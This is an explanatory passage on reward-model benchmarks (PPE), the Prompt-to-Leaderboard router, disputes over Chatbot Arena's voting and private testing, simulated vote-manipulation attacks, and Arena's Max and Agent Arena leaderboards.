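The same data helps to explain RewardBench's negative correlation. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, which include deliberately bad ones, scores on the original RewardBench correlate at 0.94 with scores on PPE's votes. Frick and colleagues chose their nine models partly for high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for RewardBench to predict. A benchmark can be good at ruling out bad reward models but useless for choosing among the best ones.

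### Scores on PPE since 2024

Researchers still use PPE, usually reporting accuracy on the votes and on the checkable answers. Some recent systems reason in writing before they judge. DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues, writes its own criteria and a critique before scoring each answer. It improves when it does this 32 times and a second model filters the results. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLM judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for identifying the better of two answers. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested many reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, which outputs a single score without written reasoning.

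| Model | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (2024) | 66.6 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgment | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 filtered judgments | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model used as a judge | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 |

Written reasoning seems to help more with judging checkable answers than with predicting votes, although Skywork-Reward-V2, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-R1, nearly matches it on checkable answers. Progress on predicting votes has been slow, and there may be little room left to improve because people often disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on an older Anthropic preference dataset, but no one has measured the equivalent agreement rate for PPE. Their September 2026 comparison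 included no LLM judge newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so it gives little idea of how well current models would do.

A reward model can also score well on the votes because it was trained on Chatbot Arena data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. One trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4% on PPE's votes, but only 60.3% on its checkable answers and 52.2% on RewardBench 2. Another, trained on a preference dataset made for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, scored 63.1% on the votes and 66.7% on RewardBench 2.

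## Prompt-to-Leaderboard: predicting votes for a single prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) uses Chatbot Arena votes to predict which language model will do best on a prompt before any model has answered it. PPE used the same kind of vote to test how well reward models judge existing answers. Frick and six co-authors released P2L in March 2025, and Frick is listed first among the paper's six equal contributors.

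The site's overall ranking is a poor guide to this because it averages over everything users ask. Only 0.6% of prompts are about SQL, a language for querying databases, so a model could be bad at SQL with little effect on its score. Frick and colleagues estimated that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means collecting around a million votes in total over several months. A ranking for one kind of SQL task, such as joining tables, would take even longer.

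### A leaderboard for each prompt

The team started with small chat models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. As with Starling's reward model, they replaced the layer that chooses the next word, but the new layer has one output for each ranked model, 130 in all. Given a prompt, the altered model returns 130 strength numbers, which together form a leaderboard for that prompt. If θ(z)_A is the strength of model A on prompt z, then

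P(B beats A | prompt z) = σ(θ(z)_B − θ(z)_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths that can change with the prompt. The team trained P2L on up to 1.5 million votes, using the same kind of penalty used to train a reward model. A vote on one SQL question also changes the predictions for similar questions, so P2L doesn't need thousands of votes on each narrow subject.

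Suppose model B scores 1.0 higher than model A on an SQL prompt and 0.5 lower on a request for a poem. B should win 73% of votes on the SQL prompt and 38% on the poem. If users ask for both equally often, B wins 55% of votes overall. The average ranking then puts B first, even for people who want poems.

P2L estimates each model's strength on a prompt without access to the models' answers, whereas a reward model scores an answer from its text alone, whichever model wrote it. One run of P2L therefore gives a full leaderboard without generating any answers, but it can't detect when a normally strong model has written a bad one. It also can't score a language model that was absent from its training votes. Arena's AutoEval can, because its reward model scores the new model's answers.

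To test P2L's predictions, the team set aside 41,507 votes on 34 widely used models. They compared P2L with a coin flip and with the ordinary leaderboard, which predicts the same result for a pair of models whatever the prompt. The ordinary leaderboard beat the coin flip, and P2L beat the ordinary leaderboard by a margin several times larger. The predictions got better with more votes and with larger versions of P2L.

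### Ties and groups of prompts

Voters can also choose "Tie" or "Tie (both bad)". These votes carry information about which prompts are hard, so the team extended the formula to use them. For ordinary ties, they added an output that sets how likely a tie is on a given prompt. For "both bad" votes, they added an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero. The lower the two real models' strengths, the more likely a "both bad" vote becomes. The probability is one in three if both have a strength of 0, and about 6% if both have a strength of 2. Because of this fixed point, a model's strength also indicates whether users find its answers acceptable, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry score does not.

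A company choosing a model needs one ranking for all its customers' prompts. Averaging each model's strengths across those prompts can put models in the wrong order. If B leads A by 3 on one prompt and trails by 1 on two others, its average lead is 0.33, which implies a win rate of 58%. But B's win rates on the three prompts are 95%, 27% and 27%, which average just under 50%. The team therefore used P2L to predict the win rate for each pair of models on each prompt, then fitted a new Bradley-Terry ranking to those predictions.

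In tests on Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, the merged rankings came close to rankings from real votes after only 100 to 250 prompts, none of which needed votes. However, P2L had already been trained on many votes for both kinds of prompts, so the tests do not show how well it would rank models on kinds of prompts that Chatbot Arena's users rarely submit.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a business could use these rankings to check whether switching models would make its service worse. In their analysis of OpenAI's models, P2L predicted that o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

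### Routing prompts to models

P2L can also work as a router. With no limit on cost, it sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. With a limit, it can choose between models at random, using probabilities that keep the average cost within budget. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per answer and beats typical opponents 45% of the time on some prompt, while an expensive one costs 5 cents and wins 65% of the time. With an average budget of 3 cents per answer, the router uses each model half the time and wins 55% of the time.

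The best router could be the one that wins most often against a given mix of opponents, or the one that would rank highest if it entered the leaderboard as a model. The team proved that both definitions lead to the same choice of probabilities, and that they could estimate the router's Arena score before releasing it. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds for every prompt, so the two definitions are no longer equivalent if voters' preferences are circular.

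The team tested cost-limited routing on Chatbot Arena with seven models and six budgets. They estimated each model's cost from its price per token (a word or piece of a word) and its average answer length on the site. The router scored higher than single models of similar cost, both overall and in creative writing.

### The live test of January 2025

The main test had no cost limit. From 19 to 27 January 2025, the team entered four P2L routers on Chatbot Arena, each choosing among the same 34 models, and collected 8,616 comparisons between the routers and public models. The best router took first place on the site with a score of 1389. The best single model, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1364. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes.

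The advantage was larger when the team compared each system's score in its worst category, where the best router led the best single model by 51 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of votes. A router can avoid a model's weak subjects by sending those prompts to other models. The largest version of P2L sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

Larger routers generally did better, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters beat those with 3 and 7 billion. The team calls this result unexplained in the main text but says in a figure caption that chance could account for it. That is plausible because, if the comparisons were evenly divided, each router had about 2,150, which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Picking the best of four uncertain scores also tends to exaggerate the lead. But all four routers scored above Gemini, so the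 case for routing does not depend on the 1.5B version.

It is unclear whether the router gave better answers or only answers that Chatbot Arena's voters liked, because P2L learned from votes on the site and was then ranked by the same kind of vote. If voters favour long, neatly formatted answers, P2L will learn which models write them. P2L adapts only to the prompt, so a personal leaderboard built from someone's past prompts reflects what they ask about, but not whether they prefer brief answers.

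The team checked for this with LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The 7B router scored 59.3, effectively tying the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 59.2. The smaller routers scored between 54.9 and 58.4. A router trained on votes could have favored ChatGPT-4o, which was one of the top models on Chatbot Arena but scored only 49.4 on LiveBench. The result shows that such a router can avoid models that give wrong answers, but it provides little evidence that choosing a different model for each question produces more correct answers than always using the best one.

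### Disputes over Chatbot Arena's votes

About a month after P2L's release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) questioned the leaderboard itself in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined data on two million votes and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, which they disclosed.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, some would score above their true level by luck, so publishing only the top score would exaggerate the model's strength. Singh's team counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

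They also found that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google had a sampling rate of up to 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. More appearances bring a developer more prompts and votes, which it can use for training. In their experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can make scores less reliable, because the remaining models no longer face the same opponents on the same mix of prompts.

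Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected that gains on Arena-Hard, which has no human voters, do not prove gains on the live site.

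Arena's figure of 11 points accounts only for luck, but a developer with many different versions can also choose the one that best suits the site's voters. Arena sees this as helping developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to the site. They also disagreed about the share of open models, though mostly over definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the critics of reporting only 8.8%, but the critics' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

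Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. Under its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and its ranking formula reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling. But developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena also gives them the conversations from these tests, so developers who test more still get more data.

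Dishonest users are a separate problem. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public dataset of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised a model by up to 20 places. Some of these votes were on matches between other models, since a false loss to a weak model hurts the target's rivals. Adding ten copies of a competitor that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals raised the target by up to 15 places.

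An attacker can raise a model's rank even with honest votes, by choosing only prompts that suit it. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. Combining selected prompts with copied competitors moved a model up by as many as 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues did not try these attacks on the live site, whose text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the largest attacks on that leaderboard would take hundreds of thousands. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to attack. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain from copied competitors from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average gain.

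### Which criticisms affect P2L and PPE

Private testing does little harm to either project. P2L learns from individual votes rather than published ranks. If selection had inflated Gemini's score, the router's true lead would be larger than 25 points. PPE's training experiment was a separate comparison of 12 models, and the team published every score.

Uneven sampling matters more for P2L, which has less evidence about rarely shown models, especially on unusual prompts. PPE avoided much of this problem by starting with votes spread evenly across 20 models.

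False votes could damage both P2L, which trains on votes, and PPE, which uses them as its answer key. In a narrow subject with few real votes, a small number of false ones might make a router choose the wrong model. A flood of selected prompts should affect P2L less than PPE, whose vote dataset reflects the site's mix of prompts. Extra Hungarian votes, for example, should mainly change P2L's predictions for Hungarian, and a company can use P2L to build a ranking from its own prompts instead of the site's. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the votes used in either project.

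A more basic problem for both projects is that models can be tuned to please Chatbot Arena's voters. Only the projects' tests with checkable answers guard against this.

### Max and Agent Arena

In February 2026 Arena released Max, a router built on more than 5 million votes. According to Arena, one version scored 1500 and came first on the overall leaderboard and in every major category. Another scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. This faster version became the default for ordinary chats, where waiting time matters as well as quality.

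It is unknown whether Frick contributed to Max. The launch post doesn't mention him or P2L. Max does the same job as P2L, and its top-scoring version is codenamed "theta-hat", the symbol the P2L paper uses for its trained model, but theta-hat is also standard notation for any statistical estimate.

In May 2026 Arena extended Max to search, images and web development. Arena reported that Max beat every model it could send prompts to on all the relevant leaderboards except two for image editing, where it came second. On questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to one OpenAI model and gained 12 points by sending the rest to other models. These comparisons cover only the models available when Arena last trained Max, so a strong new model can overtake it until the next update.

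For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, Arena no longer relies on pairs of answers. It launched a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, in June 2026. Arena assigns a random model to each session and records what happens. The original ranking combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections
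- how quickly it recovered from command-line errors
- whether it tried to use tools that do not exist

A model's score on each signal is the difference between its average result and that of a model chosen at random. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's sessions and in 60% of sessions with a randomly chosen model, the first model's score is 10 percentage points. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise give their hardest tasks to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse.

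The results still depend on what Arena chooses to count. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the original measure of how well agents took corrections gave no credit to a model that needed no correction. Arena changed the measure in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. In October it fixed a similar flaw in the command-line measure, and many models changed rank.

Routers matter more here than in chat because of cost. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points and a median cost of $33.11 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291 at $2.17, about a fifteenth of the cost. In October 2026, Arena released a version of Max for agents and reported that it performed on a par with the leading models at 37% lower cost.

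Frick and colleagues showed that P2L's training procedure can also predict counts or numerical scores instead of pairwise votes if a suitable statistical model replaces Bradley-Terry. Researchers could therefore train a version to predict an agent's chance of success, or its cost, from the user's request.
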